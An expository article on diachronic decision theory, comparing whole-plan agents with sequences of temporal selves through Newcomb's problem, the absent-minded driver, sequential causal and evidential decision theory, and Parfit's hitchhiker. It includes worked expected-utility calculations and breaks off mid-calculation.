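# Diachronic decision theory: treating a decision-maker as a sequence of temporal selves

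## One agent or many selves: the background

Diachronic decision theory studies choices that stretch over time, where a person settles on a plan at one moment and has to carry it out later. She can be described as a single agent who picks a whole plan and then carries it out (a *whole-plan agent*), or as a series of *temporal selves*. A temporal self, which some philosophers call a "time-slice", is the decision-maker at one moment, with the evidence, preferences and options she has then. Each self chooses only her own act. The choice of description usually makes no difference, but it can matter a lot when somebody else acts on a forecast of what the person will do later.

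Ann, a student with an exam on Monday, is deciding on Friday evening what to do on Saturday. Her flatmate has flu, and Ann puts her own chance of waking up ill at 20%. If she is well, a day's work would be worth 10 to her and a day off 4. If she is ill, a day's work would be worth 1 and a day in bed 3. These numbers are utilities, which measure how much she wants each outcome. A *policy* is a rule that assigns an act to every situation she might face, and its *expected utility* is the sum of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. "Work if well, rest if ill" has an expected utility of 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 3 = 8.6, compared with 8.2 for "work whatever happens" and 3.8 for "rest whatever happens", so Ann adopts the first. Her comparison is *ex ante*, meaning that she judges from the standpoint of her earliest self, before she has observed anything.

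Game theorists call such a rule a strategy, which Rapsch (2025), in *On the Foundations of Dynamic Games and Probability*, describes as "a complete contingent plan of action". His example is a diner whose plan specifies which of two restaurants she will enter and what she would eat in each, including the one she does not plan to visit.

On Saturday Ann wakes up well. If she is a whole-plan agent, she has nothing left to decide, because Friday's policy already covers this morning. If she is a series of selves, Saturday's Ann makes her own decision: she compares 10 with 4, and she also gets to work. The two descriptions can give different results if her tastes change overnight, so that by morning a day off is worth 12 to her. They can also give different results when her tastes stay the same. Suppose a friend will lend Ann her notes on Friday night, but only if she expects Ann to use them.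 The friend is then a *predictor*, someone who acts on a reliable forecast of what a later self will do. Nothing Saturday's Ann does can change whether she has the notes, but the friend's decision on Friday depended on what Saturday's Ann was going to do.

### Newcomb's problem and three decision theories

The best-known puzzle about a predictor is Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick discussed in 1969. An agent faces a clear box with $1,000 in it and an opaque box that holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. She may take both boxes or only the opaque one. A predictor with a record of being right 99% of the time has already forecast her choice and set the contents of the opaque box, which can no longer change. The predictor put $1,000,000 in it if she expected the agent to take only that box, and left it empty if she expected the agent to take both.

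In *Functional Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) apply three theories to the problem, using dollars to represent utility. All three rank acts by expected utility, which is calculated by multiplying each possible outcome's utility by the probability that it would come about if the agent performed the act, then adding the results. The theories differ in what "if" means in this calculation.

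Under *evidential decision theory* (EDT), the agent should choose the act with the highest expected value, given the evidence that she performs it. If she learns that she takes only the opaque box, she can be 99% sure that it is full, so the act is worth 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000. (Yudkowsky and Soares give $999,000 here by mistake.) If she learns that she takes both boxes, she can be only 1% sure that the opaque box is full, so the act is worth 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000, and she therefore takes only the opaque box.

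Under *causal decision theory* (CDT), she should choose the act with the best expected causal effects. The predictor has already acted, so nothing she does now can affect what is in the opaque box. Call the probability that it is full *p*. Taking only the opaque box is worth *p* × $1,000,000, and taking both is worth *p* × $1,000,000 + $1,000. Taking both is worth $1,000 more whatever *p* is, so she takes both. The predictor can follow this reasoning too, so a follower of CDT will usually find the opaque box empty and get $1,000.

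Yudkowsky and Soares propose *functional decision theory* (FDT), in which the agent chooses as if she were setting the output of her decision procedure wherever anyone runs it or predicts it. They compare this to two pocket calculators on opposite sides of the globe. Neither influences the other, but if both work and someone enters 6288 + 1048 into each, both will show 7336. The predictor has in effect run the agent's reasoning. So when the agent supposes that this reasoning ends in "take one box", she must suppose that the predictor's copy did too, and the chance of a full box is 99%. When she supposes that it ends in "take both", the chance is 1%. The expected values are again $990,000 for one box and $11,000 for both, so she takes one box.

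EDT and FDT give the same figures here, but they differ in the smoking lesion problem. In this fictional case, an arterial lesion makes people love smoking and also gives 99% of them a fatal cancer. Smoking itself is harmless, and people without the lesion get the cancer 1% of the time. A follower of standard EDT gives up smoking because smoking would be evidence that she has the lesion. Followers of CDT and FDT both smoke. The lesion contains no model of anyone's reasoning, so a functional decision theorist sees only a correlation that her decision does not change.

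When critics complain that followers of CDT end up poor in Newcomb's problem, its defenders usually reply that the predictor has set out to reward irrational people. Yudkowsky and Soares respond that the predictor rewards a predicted act, however the agent arrives at it, so anyone can collect the reward by predictably taking one box. This seems right as an answer to the charge of unfairness. It is less persuasive to somebody already standing in front of the boxes, because causal decision theorists accept that people who take one box are richer but deny that leaving the $1,000 behind makes them so. FDT also has an unsolved problem. A procedure that ends in "take one box" could not have ended differently given the same inputs, so the agent has to reason about what would follow from an impossibility. Yudkowsky and Soares admit that nobody has a satisfactory account of how to do this, though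 they think the gap is technical.

Newcomb's problem already contains two temporal selves, and the earlier one wants an act that the later one will not perform. Suppose a follower of CDT is offered a contract, before the predictor makes a forecast, that will force her to leave the $1,000 behind. She signs, because signing now causes the predictor to expect her to take one box. On the figures above, the contract raises her expected payoff from $11,000 to $990,000, so she should be willing to pay up to $979,000 for it. Without the contract, she takes both boxes an hour later, even though she still follows the same theory.

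EDT runs into similar trouble when both boxes are transparent and the predictor fills the second box only if she expects the agent to leave the $1,000 after seeing both boxes full. Once a follower of EDT sees the million, her choice gives her no further evidence about whether it is there, so she takes both boxes. The predictor foresees this and will almost always have left the second box empty. Before seeing the boxes, the follower of EDT would therefore pay to be blindfolded. The follower of FDT leaves the $1,000 even when she can see the million, because she asks which response to two full boxes works out best given that the predictor has foreseen it. Yudkowsky and Soares prefer a version of FDT in which the agent chooses among policies instead of single acts. This brings her close to the whole-plan agent, but it also means that she leaves behind money she can see, which many people find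 the hardest thing to accept about her.

### Where the idea of successive selves came from

Economists began treating the decision-maker as divided because of cases like Ann's change of taste. In *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, Strotz (1955) asked what a person should do if she can foresee that she will later abandon the plan that now looks best to her. She can precommit by arranging things so that her later self has to do what her present self wants. If she can't, she should rule out every plan she would not follow through and choose the best of the rest. So if Ann knows on Friday that she will stay in bed on Saturday, she might do some of the work on Friday night.

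Later economists turned this into a game in which each period's self is a separate player with her own preferences, who chooses her move based on what she expects the others to do. They also distinguished the person who foresees her later selves' behaviour from the naive one who does not. They mostly studied behaviour, asking how people will save, spend and borrow if their preferences change over time. Shefrin and Thaler (1978), in *An Economic Theory of Self-Control*, complained that this work had avoided what they saw as the central issue, self-control.

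Most of these writers use the selves as a modelling device, but Jamison and Wegener, in *Multiple Selves in Intertemporal Choice*, propose that people treat their future selves as truly separate persons. They cite studies in which the brain systems people use to think about other minds resemble those they use to imagine themselves in the future. This is some evidence about how people picture the future, but it leaves open what a rational person owes to her own plan.

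Philosophers asked what people have reason to do. In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) argues against the Self-interest Theory, according to which each person has most reason to do whatever would make her life as a whole go best, with equal weight on every part of her future. One rival is the Present-aim Theory, according to which she has most reason to do what best achieves the aims she has now. Parfit illustrates the difference with his own untidiness. At any given moment, he best achieves his present aims by not wasting energy on tidying up. But because he never tidies up, he achieves less at each later moment than he could have. In his terms, he does the best he can as "I at each time" but does worse as "I over time", much as two prisoners who each look after themselves can both end up with longer sentences.

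Parfit thinks that bad results over a lifetime do not show that the Present-aim Theory defeats itself, because the theory is only about what a person has reason to do at each time. He adds that a believer in self-interest who makes this objection must explain why self-interest does not also fail when it goes badly for a group of people. His argument builds on a question from the Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick, who wondered why anyone should be more concerned about her own future feelings than about the feelings of other people. Parfit doubts that a self-interested person can justify giving special weight to herself but not to the present moment.

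Parfit also writes of "successive selves", which differ from temporal selves. He draws the line between one self and the next where psychological connections such as memory, intention and character have grown weak, and he lets the speaker decide where that is, as a historian decides where medieval England ends and Tudor England begins. His best-known illustration is a young Russian socialist of the nineteenth century who will inherit large estates in several years. The young man signs a document that will give the land to the peasants and that can be revoked only with his wife's consent. He then makes her promise to refuse that consent even if he later asks for it, because he thinks that a man without his ideals would be somebody else. That change would happen over years, whereas Ann on Friday and Ann on Saturday are plainly one self in Parfit's sense. They are still two temporal selves,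 because Saturday's Ann has different evidence and options.

Present-day decision theory's idea of a momentary self comes more from a newer debate about belief. In *Time-Slice Rationality* (2015), Hedden asks whether rationality requires consistency over time. He imagines a physicist, Frank, who favours one interpretation of quantum mechanics at breakfast, another by mid-morning and a third at lunch, with no new evidence in between. He compares Frank with a conference of physicists who disagree just as widely. Frank looks irrational and the conference does not, which suggests that people must agree with their past selves but need not agree with their colleagues. Hedden argues instead that the physicists may disagree because they have different evidence, while Frank has the same evidence all day and so would have to hold the same beliefs all day, even if he were a different person at each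 meal.

Hedden draws from this the thesis he calls *time-slice rationality*, on which the standards of rationality apply to two temporal selves of one person much as they apply to two people. The thesis has two parts. What a person ought to believe at a time does not depend directly on what she believes at other times, and her opinions about her own past and future beliefs play the same role as her opinions about other people's. Her past beliefs can still matter indirectly, because her memory of yesterday's view is part of today's state of mind and can count as evidence. Hedden bases the thesis on puzzles about personal identity and a mild assumption about what rationality depends on. He does not claim that people literally consist of slices.

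His article covers only belief. DiGiovanni, who supports time-slice rationality in *Against dynamic consistency*, cites Hedden's paper "Options and Diachronic Tragedy" for its application to sequences of decisions. Applied to action, the thesis suggests that a plan an agent makes on Friday has no more direct authority over her Saturday self than a plan some other sensible person made for her. Gold (2021) reaches a related conclusion about temptation. She argues that either resisting or giving in can be a rational means to an agent's ends, depending on whether the agent identifies with her momentary self or with the person over time, and that some further kind of reason is needed to show that she ought to resist.

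### Two cases that pull the descriptions apart

In Parfit's hitchhiker, which grew out of a story in *Reasons and Persons*, a driver who is very good at detecting lies will carry a stranded traveller out of the desert only if he expects her to pay him when they reach town. By then she has already been rescued, so paying can only make her poorer.

In *mechanical blackmail*, a blackmailer can start a program that will publish ruinous information about his victim unless she pays him. He starts it only if he predicts that she will pay. Once the program is running, she loses much less by paying than by refusing.

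A temporal self who asks only what her act will now bring about treats the predictor's move as settled, which it is. She therefore keeps her money once she is in town, and she pays the blackmailer. A whole-plan agent compares policies, and the value of a policy includes whatever the predictor does on foreseeing it. She pays the driver, because travellers who would pay get rescued, and refuses the blackmailer, because he leaves alone people who would refuse. The later self withholds a payment the plan requires in the first case and makes one the plan rules out in the second, so the conflict is hard to attribute to greed or weakness of will. It also doesn't come from a change in tastes, as Ann's did when she woke up wanting a day off. The traveller wants the same things in town as in the desert, but what she is advised to do still depends on whether she is treated as one agent or as a sequence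 of selves.

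## How the model works, and when the selves agree with the plan

The traveller and the blackmail victim both depart from the best plan even though what they want doesn't change. Most people with steady tastes stick to the plan, and a precise condition distinguishes the two cases.

In the model, a temporal self's evidence is whatever she has observed and still remembers. Her preferences are a utility function over final outcomes, and her options include only acts she can perform at that moment. She also has beliefs about what the other selves did or will do. On Saturday morning, for example, Ann knows that she is well, values a day's work at 10 and a day off at 4, can get up or stay in bed, and remembers what Friday's Ann did.

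In *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall*, Piccione and Rubinstein (1997) describe how to turn any decision problem into a game between selves. They assign a separate player to each state of information in which the person might have to act, and every player has the person's payoffs. So the Ann who wakes up well and the Ann who wakes up ill are two players, although only one of them will move.

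### Solving the model from the end

*Backward induction* solves such a game by starting with the last self. It determines what she would do in each situation she might face, then does the same for the self before her, treating the last self's choices as fixed, and so on back to the present.

Suppose Ann is certain to be well on Saturday, but her tastes will change overnight, so that by morning she will value a day off at 12 and a day's work still at 10. On Friday evening she can go out or study. Friday's Ann values an evening out followed by a day's work at 10, an evening out followed by a day off at 4, and an evening's study followed by a day off at 6. Saturday's Ann will take the day off whatever she did on Friday. Friday's Ann can therefore choose only between the outcomes she values at 4 and 6, so by backward induction she studies.

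A *naive* chooser picks the plan that now looks best and assumes that her later selves will follow it. Ann therefore goes out, stays in bed on Saturday and gets 4 by Friday's standards. A *sophisticated* chooser predicts what her later selves will do and chooses her best act given that prediction, which gets Ann 6. A *resolute* chooser carries out the plan because she adopted it. Ann then goes out, works on Saturday and gets 10, though it is disputed whether Saturday's Ann has any good reason to follow the plan.

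If Ann's tastes stay the same, all three choosers do the same thing, because Saturday's Ann wants to do what Friday's Ann planned. Piccione and Rubinstein describe a general result of this kind, which they call the "no single improvement" property. If the person never forgets what she knew or did, a policy is the best one if no self can do better by changing only her own act in the situation she has reached. Solving the problem piece by piece then gives the same answer as solving it all at once.

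### The condition for agreement

Write π for a policy and π(*x*) for the act it prescribes in situation *x*. If exactly one of the situations will come about, the policy's value is

V(π) = Σₓ P(*x* | π) × U(π(*x*) | *x*),

where P(*x* | π) is the chance of reaching *x* for somebody who has that policy, and U(π(*x*) | *x*) is the expected utility of the prescribed act once she is there. For Ann's original problem the sum has two terms, 0.8 × 10 for waking up well and working, and 0.2 × 3 for waking up ill and resting. If a person must act several times, the formula applies to the situations at one date, and the utility of an act includes whatever follows from it under the rest of the policy.

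A whole-plan agent maximises the entire sum. A later self in *x* maximises only U, because she is already there and the chance of getting there no longer affects her decision.

These two aims usually lead to the same act. Let π be the best policy, and suppose that it prescribes act *a* in situation *x*. Let π′ be a policy that prescribes *b* in *x* and is otherwise the same. Suppose too that swapping *a* for *b* affects neither the chance of reaching *x* nor anything that happens when *x* does not come about. All the other terms in the two sums are then equal, and subtracting one sum from the other leaves

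V(π′) − V(π) = P(*x*) × [U(*b* | *x*) − U(*a* | *x*)].

The left-hand side cannot be positive, because π is the best policy. If *x* has any chance of coming about, the bracket cannot be positive either, so the self in *x* does not prefer *b* and therefore agrees with the plan.

The argument works only if the selves share a utility function, since otherwise the later self maximises a different U from the one in the plan. The later self must also update on her evidence in the usual way, so that her beliefs in *x* are the earlier self's beliefs conditional on *x*. Piccione and Rubinstein use the same step in one of their proofs. They split a plan's value into the part from outcomes that bypass a situation and the part from outcomes that pass through it, and write the second part as the chance of reaching the situation times the value from there on.

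A predictor violates the condition on the chance of reaching *x*. Suppose both boxes in Newcomb's problem are transparent and the predictor is again right 99% of the time. If an agent's policy is to leave the $1,000 when she sees two full boxes and take it when the second box is empty, she has a 99% chance of seeing both boxes full. Her policy is worth 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $1,000 = $990,010. An agent who always takes both boxes has a 1% chance of seeing them full, and her policy is worth $11,000, as it was with the second box closed. But a self who is looking at two full boxes compares $1,001,000 with $1,000,000. Both amounts are correct, but her calculation no longer includes the 99% and 1% chances of seeing two full boxes, which were the only reason to leave the $1,000.

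In the ordinary Newcomb problem, the second box is closed, so the agent faces the same two boxes whatever her policy is, and the chance of reaching her situation is always 1. A follower of CDT still disagrees with the best plan, because her policy affects how likely the closed box is to contain the million, and she ignores that effect when she compares her acts. For her, the condition for agreement must therefore cover facts she cannot see as well as the situation she can. A follower of EDT agrees with the plan, because she treats her act as evidence about the closed box and so calculates the same figures that the plan is based on.

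The requirement about what happens when *x* does not occur also matters. In one example, a predictor tosses a coin and asks for $100 if it lands tails. If it lands heads, the predictor pays $10,000, but only to someone who would have paid the $100 on tails. The chance of tails is one half under every policy, but the best policy is still to pay, and the self who sees tails still prefers to keep the $100.

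Even when no self wants to depart from the best plan, the selves may settle on a worse one. Suppose that two selves each go left or right, and that the later one cannot remember what the earlier one did. The person gets 2 if both go right, 1 if both go left, and nothing if they differ. The best plan is for both to go right, and neither self wants to depart from it. But if each expects the other to go left, each does best by going left too. *Imperfect-Recall Games* (2024) points out that raising the best payoff in an example like this can make the worse outcome arbitrarily bad compared with the best plan. The problem disappears if the later self remembers which way the earlier one went, because she will then go the same way.

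### The absent-minded driver

Forgetting can also make a person's act affect which situation she is in, even without a predictor. In Piccione and Rubinstein's best-known example, a driver in a bar plans her way home. The first motorway exit leads to a dangerous area, worth 0, and the second leads home, worth 4. If she drives past both, she spends the night in a motel, worth 1. The exits look alike, and when she comes to one she cannot remember whether she has already passed another. In the bar, she can choose only a single probability *p* of driving on at each exit.

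She gets home if she drives on once and then turns off, which has probability *p*(1 − *p*), and she reaches the motel with probability *p*². Her policy is therefore worth 4*p*(1 − *p*) + *p*² = 4*p* − 3*p*². This reaches its maximum of 4/3 when *p* is 2/3. Always driving on is worth 1, and always turning off 0.

Now she is at an exit. Under this plan she reaches the first exit on every trip and the second on two trips out of three, so three-fifths of the exits she reaches are first exits, and she gives probability 3/5 to being at the first. Suppose she assumes that her self at the other exit will stick to the plan and drive on with probability 2/3. Turning off now is worth 3/5 × 0 + 2/5 × 4 = 8/5. If she drives on from the first exit, she gets home with probability 1/3 and reaches the motel with probability 2/3, which is worth 2 on average. If she drives on from the second, she reaches the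 motel, which is worth 1. Driving on is therefore worth 3/5 × 2 + 2/5 × 1 = 8/5 as well, so she has no reason to change the plan.

No other probability passes this test. If *p* were lower than 2/3, she would prefer to drive on, and if it were higher, she would prefer to turn off. She reaches the same answer at the bar and at the exit because a small increase in *p* affects the plan's value through what she does at the first exit and through what she does at the second, weighted by her chance of getting that far. Her belief at the exit weights these two effects in the same proportion, 3 to 2, so the self at the exit becomes indifferent at the same value of *p* where the plan stops improving.

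Tewolde, Oesterheld and colleagues (2023) generalise this in *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games*. They consider selves who follow CDT, hold beliefs like the driver's, and take all other choices as given. No such self wants to depart from a policy if and only if the policy satisfies the standard first-order conditions for a maximum of the plan's value. The best plan always meets these conditions, but some inferior plans can too, as in the example of going left or right.

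Piccione and Rubinstein called the driver's situation a paradox, not a case of agreement, because they first considered a driver who reviews her whole policy at the exit and assumes that her new decision will also apply at any later exit. If she gives probability 3/5 to being at the first exit, her best new policy is to drive on with probability 1/3. But turning off more often makes her less likely to reach the second exit, so she has to revise her belief too. Her belief and policy are consistent only when she drives on with probability 4/9. Judged from the bar, that policy is worth 32/27, or about 1.19, which is less than the 4/3 she could have had. She has learned nothing surprising, since she knew she would come to an exit, and her tastes have not changed.

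Aumann, Hart and Perry (1997), in *The Absent-Minded Driver*, replied that the considerations in the bar and at the exit do differ, but that there is no paradox or inconsistency. At one exit the driver can decide only what she does there, and she knows that she must reason the same way at the other. She should therefore compare her two acts while holding her policy at the other exit fixed, which gives 2/3 again. In *The Forgetful Passenger* (1997), a shorter companion piece, they add that, in general, the decision that is best at the planning stage is also best at the action stage. Piccione and Rubinstein had included this reasoning in their original paper as a "modified" version of the model, and had proved that every optimal policy is consistent with it. They also accepted that the driver ought to follow the plan she made in the bar. The two sides disagree about whether the reasoning available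 at the exit supports that plan.

In their response, *The Absent-Minded Driver's Paradox* (1997), Piccione and Rubinstein refused to treat any one way of reasoning as the only correct one. Aumann, Hart and Perry had said that controlling the other exit would take a "mysterious psychic process". Piccione and Rubinstein asked what mysterious process would lead a driver to regard her change of mind as an isolated event that is no evidence of her future behaviour, when identical circumstances lie ahead. They also imagined a computer program that advises the driver at each exit. She can type Y to follow the advice, or N to replace the program with one that will drive on with some fixed probability at this exit and any later one. If the program advises driving on with probability 2/3 and the replacement would do so with probability 1/3, typing N looks better, since it is worth 1.8 to her and typing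 Y is worth 1.6.

This test is less damaging than it looks, because the figure of 1.8 assumes that the driver would have typed Y at an earlier exit. If she is the sort of person who types N, she always types it at the first exit, and her policy is worth only 1 when evaluated from the bar. For temporal selves as defined here, Aumann, Hart and Perry have the stronger argument, because each self's options include only her own act. But Piccione and Rubinstein are right that the driver's choice at one exit is evidence about her choice at the other, and a follower of EDT would take that evidence into account.

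Whether she then disagrees with the plan depends on how she forms her beliefs. The driver above counted exits. She might instead count journeys, giving each complete journey the probability it had in the bar and dividing that probability equally between the exits along it. There are then four ways of reasoning at the exit:

| How she forms her belief | What she takes her choice to settle | Probability of driving on that she can stick to | Its value from the bar |
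|---|---|---|---|
| Counts exits | This exit only | 2/3 | 1.33 |
| Counts exits | Both exits | 4/9 | 1.19 |
| Counts journeys | Both exits | 2/3 | 1.33 |
| Counts journeys | This exit only | about 0.74 | 1.32 |

The driver who counts exits and also supposes that she controls both of them gives the second exit too much weight, because it enters through both her belief and her choice. Tewolde and colleagues avoid this double counting by pairing CDT with counting exits and EDT with counting journeys. Under either pairing, the driver has no reason to depart from the best plan.

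Mixing them can also cost money. Piccione and Rubinstein describe a person who will make one stop if a coin lands heads and two if it lands tails, and who cannot tell the stops apart. If she counts journeys, she gives heads a probability of one half at every stop. She will then accept a bet that pays her $1.10 on heads and costs her $1 on tails. If somebody offers it at every stop, she gains $1.10 half the time and loses $2 the other half. She would refuse if she noticed that, after tails, accepting at one stop means accepting at both.

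The driver agrees with her plan only if she can randomise. If she can only decide to turn off or drive on, the best plan is to drive on, which is worth 1. When she reaches an exit, she gives each location a probability of one half, so turning off looks as if it is worth 2. But if she is a person who turns off, she must be at the first exit, where she ought to drive on, so her reasoning goes in a circle. Piccione and Rubinstein think that the paradox is strongest here, and Aumann, Hart and Perry's argument about *p* does not remove it. The two selves can also agree about what to do but disagree about what it is worth. The computer scientists Grove and Halpern, who took part in the same exchange, noticed that the driver would consider 4/3 a fair price for her prospects in the bar but would refuse it at the first exit, where she values them at 8/5.

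Later work has mostly followed Aumann, Hart and Perry. *Bargaining with Absentmindedness* (2025) uses their reading to define how a forgetful negotiator should respond to offers, and *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* (2026) has each self ask whether it would do better to deviate "just this one time". Part of the reason is convenience, since finding the best plan for a forgetful agent is computationally intractable in general, while standard optimisation methods can search for a policy that no self wants to depart from.

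### EDT and CDT over a sequence of acts

In *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory*, Everitt, Leike and Hutter (2018) ask how EDT and CDT should work for an agent who alternates between acting and observing. They have in mind AI systems, whose surroundings may contain information about them, such as a copy of their source code. The agent has a probabilistic model of the world that includes her own future acts and a *hidden state*, which she cannot observe directly but which may influence both her observations and her acts. In Newcomb's problem, the hidden state is the content of the closed box.

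They define a policy's value recursively, as the expected sum of the next observation's utility and the value of continuing with the policy from there. They use backward induction again, so a policy qualifies only if, after every possible history, the act it prescribes has the highest value given that the agent will follow the policy later. An agent who plans to do one thing and then does another is the naive chooser. In their view, she has planned badly because she was wrong about her own future acts. They also give the agent a fixed lifetime, because an agent who always looks the same number of steps ahead cares about a different stretch of time at each step, so her selves don't share a utility function.

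The theories differ only in the probability they assign to the next observation. In *action-evidential* decision theory, the agent conditions this probability on her history and the act she is about to perform. In *policy-evidential* decision theory, she also conditions on the later acts in her policy. In sequential causal decision theory (CDT), she uses the probability the observation would have if something from outside set her act. In a causal graph, whose arrows run from causes to effects, such an *intervention* fixes a variable and deletes the arrows into it. Her act then still has effects, but it gives her no information about its usual causes.

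Their example of the difference between the two evidential theories is a version of the smoking lesion. A parasite makes people ill and also makes them fond of cats. The agent can pay a doctor to test for the parasite and remove it. If she does not, she may later come across a kitten, and petting it would be pleasant but would suggest that she has the parasite. Followers of either evidential theory leave the kitten alone. The policy-evidential agent concludes from the start that, because she would not pet a kitten, she probably doesn't have the parasite, so she saves the doctor's fee. The action-evidential agent learns nothing from an act she has not yet performed, so she goes to the doctor. The follower of CDT goes to the doctor and also pets the kitten.

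CDT has only one sequential version. An intervention on tomorrow's act cannot change what the agent observes today, and it gives her no evidence about the hidden state because it cuts the act off from its causes. Everitt and colleagues prove that the probability of her next observation is the same whether she intervenes on her entire future policy, act by act, or only on her present act.

Despite its name, policy-evidential decision theory treats the agent as a series of selves. Everitt and colleagues consider whether such an agent could make rain less likely by planning to do something out of character if it rains. If the plan were sincere, it would be evidence against rain. But once it is raining, the strange act is usually not the best one available, so the self at that time will not perform it, and the agent knows this in advance. The agent therefore has to pick from the policies that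 each self will carry out when her turn comes, whereas a whole-plan agent could adopt a policy for its effect on the chance of rain.

The verdicts of sequential CDT also depend on how the modeller divides uncertainty between the hidden state and the environment. If the modeller moves all the uncertainty out of the hidden state and treats it as chance in the environment, the evidential agents behave as before, but the causal agent may not. With only one possible hidden state left, the causal agent agrees with the action-evidential agent everywhere. Everitt and colleagues say nobody has a general principle for deciding which uncertainty belongs where.

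### Intervening on an act, a decision rule or a whole theory

The proof that CDT has only one sequential version relies on treating a policy as a list of acts. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli, 2023) instead uses a *mechanised* causal graph, in which each ordinary variable has another variable that determines how it responds to its causes. For a decision, this other variable is the agent's *decision rule*, which is the same as her policy when the problem has only one decision. An accurate prediction depends on the decision rule, so the graph has a path from the rule to the prediction and another from the rule to the act.

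The agent's choice then depends on where she intervenes. In Newcomb's problem, intervening on her act cuts its link to the rule and leaves the prediction unchanged, so she takes both boxes. If she intervenes on the rule instead, the prediction changes along with the act, and she takes one box. Everitt, Leike and Hutter found no difference between intervening on acts and intervening on policies because their graph has no separate policy variable that a predictor could respond to.

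Choosing a rule is not enough to make a later self agree with the plan. Suppose the agent sees two full transparent boxes and asks which rule is best, given what she sees. The million is there under either rule, so she still prefers the rule that takes both boxes. MacDermott and colleagues conclude that to act as she would have wanted to commit herself to act, she must both choose the rule and stop conditioning on her observation, a combination they call "updatelessness". In the formula, conditioning on *x* sets the chance of reaching *x* to 1 for every policy, so P(*x* | π) affects her choice only if she does not condition on *x*.

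The graphs also separate this from another feature of FDT. Suppose an agent plays a prisoner's dilemma against a twin who runs the same source code. Each does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Neither has anything to observe, so it makes no difference whether they condition on observations. If the agent intervenes on the physical result of running her own code, her twin's policy stays the same and she defects. If she follows FDT, she instead supposes that the code gives a different result wherever it runs, so her twin's policy changes with hers and she cooperates. MacDermott and colleagues admit that nobody can yet say how an agent would find out, by observation or experiment, what would follow from such a change.

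The graphs also help define predictors. Suppose the predictor in the transparent version forecasts whether the agent will take one box, and the agent resolves to take one box only if the second is empty. Any forecast will then be wrong, so the predictor cannot be reliable. MacDermott and colleagues avoid this contradiction by having the predictor forecast what the agent would do on seeing one particular thing, such as two full boxes. This forecast is about the agent's policy, so the formula can give every policy a definite chance of reaching each situation.

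Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, intervenes further back still, on the decision theory that a person follows. Sjölander considers a policy-maker who could influence how a whole population makes decisions, perhaps through education, and who wants people to do as well as possible on average. Sjölander separates the facts from each person's subjective model of the world, which may be wrong. If everyone's relevant beliefs are correct, and the theory people follow affects their welfare only through the acts it leads to, then CDT does at least as well as EDT. The second assumption, much like the condition for agreement, rules out a world that rewards or punishes people for what they are disposed to do.

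Newcomb's problem violates that assumption if the predictor can detect which theory a person follows. Let *x* now stand for the small sum and *z* for the large one, and let Δ be the increase in the probability of a "both boxes" forecast when people switch from EDT to CDT. Sjölander shows that followers of CDT do better on average if Δ is less than *x*/*z*. With $1,000 and $1,000,000, that threshold is 0.001. If a predictor is right 99% of the time and her forecasts change whenever people switch, Δ is 0.98 and followers of EDT end up $979,000 richer on average. But a predictor can be accurate without responding to a switch. She might base her forecasts on age and education, which affect the theory that people tend to hold. If a teacher converted everyone to CDT, her forecasts would not change, Δ would be 0, and the converts would each gain $1,000.

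A predictor's past success therefore does not show whether changing one's policy would change her forecast. So P(*x* | π) must be the chance that someone who actually adopts policy π reaches situation *x*. Sjölander models a single decision and leaves repeated choices to future research. MacDermott and colleagues also model only one decision, while Everitt, Leike and Hutter allow many but have no variable for the policy.

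## Parfit's hitchhiker as a problem between two selves

The driver in Parfit's hitchhiker makes an everyday prediction when he listens to a stranger's promise, watches her face and decides whether to believe her. Her chance of reaching the city therefore depends on what she would do once she got there.

### Parfit's version and "rational irrationality"

In Parfit's own version, the hitchhiker faces a night in the desert rather than death. His car breaks down at midnight, and he stops the only other driver, a stranger. He offers a great reward for a lift home, but he can pay only when they arrive. He can't lie convincingly, because a blush or his tone of voice always gives him away. He is also "never self-denying", Parfit's term for someone who never does what he believes will be worse for himself. Once he was home, paying would be worse for him than not paying, so he knows he would break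 his promise. The stranger can tell, and leaves him in the desert for the night.

Parfit argues that the man cannot get home by simply deciding to keep his promise, because a person cannot decide to do what he knows he will not do. To decide sincerely, he would have to believe that he will sometimes act against his own interests. If that belief is true, he is not the man in the story, who is never self-denying.

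Parfit uses the case to test the Self-interest Theory. According to this theory, it is irrational for a person to do what he believes will be worse for himself, and the most rational disposition is never to do so. Yet a man with this disposition is stuck all night, while a trustworthy man gets home. Parfit calls the theory "indirectly self-defeating" for such people, because the disposition makes their lives go worse even if they act on it without mistakes. He denies that this refutes the theory. If everyone has most reason to do what is best for himself, then a man who would gain by becoming trustworthy has most reason to become so if he can.

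The trustworthy man then pays, which is irrational according to the Self-interest Theory. Parfit thinks a sensible theory of rationality can recommend that people make themselves act irrationally, and he illustrates this with a robbery based on the work of the economist Thomas Schelling. A robber orders Parfit to open his safe and threatens to shoot his children one by one. Refusing is dangerous, and so is giving in, since the robber may kill the witnesses anyway. Parfit swallows a drug that makes him very irrational for a short time. He reels about the room and tells the man to go ahead and kill the children he loves, so the robber's threats no longer work. Parfit calls this "rational irrationality", because it was rational to take the drug but what he does under its influence is irrational.

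Parfit uses the example against a principle that might seem to show that the hitchhiker who pays is not irrational. On this principle, if it is rational to acquire a motive and irrational to lose it, it cannot be irrational to act on it. While the robber is in the house, it would be irrational for Parfit to sober up, but his ravings are still irrational, so the principle is false. The example is convincing against the general principle, but it settles less about the hitchhiker, because calmly paying a promised reward is not much like raving under a drug. The principle would not have justified his payment anyway, because his trustworthiness has served its purpose by the time he gets home, and unless he expects to need another lift, he would gain by losing it before he pays.

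### The whole-plan agent pays

Later versions of the story have higher stakes. Yudkowsky's first version, in a passage that Academian and Heighn reproduce in *Parfit's Hitchhiker*, has a fare of $100 and two perfectly selfish people. The driver is Paul Ekman, a psychologist known for reading tiny facial movements. When the traveller says that she will pay, Ekman tells her she is lying and drives off. In the later version by Yudkowsky and Soares, the traveller would withdraw the $1,000 fare from a cash machine in the city, and dying in the desert is as bad for her as losing $1,000,000. The driver cannot enforce the agreement, but he detects lies with 99% accuracy.

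Suppose that he errs equally often in both directions, so that he believes 99% of the travellers who would pay and 1% of those who would not. If reaching the city and keeping her money counts as zero, the two policies are worth

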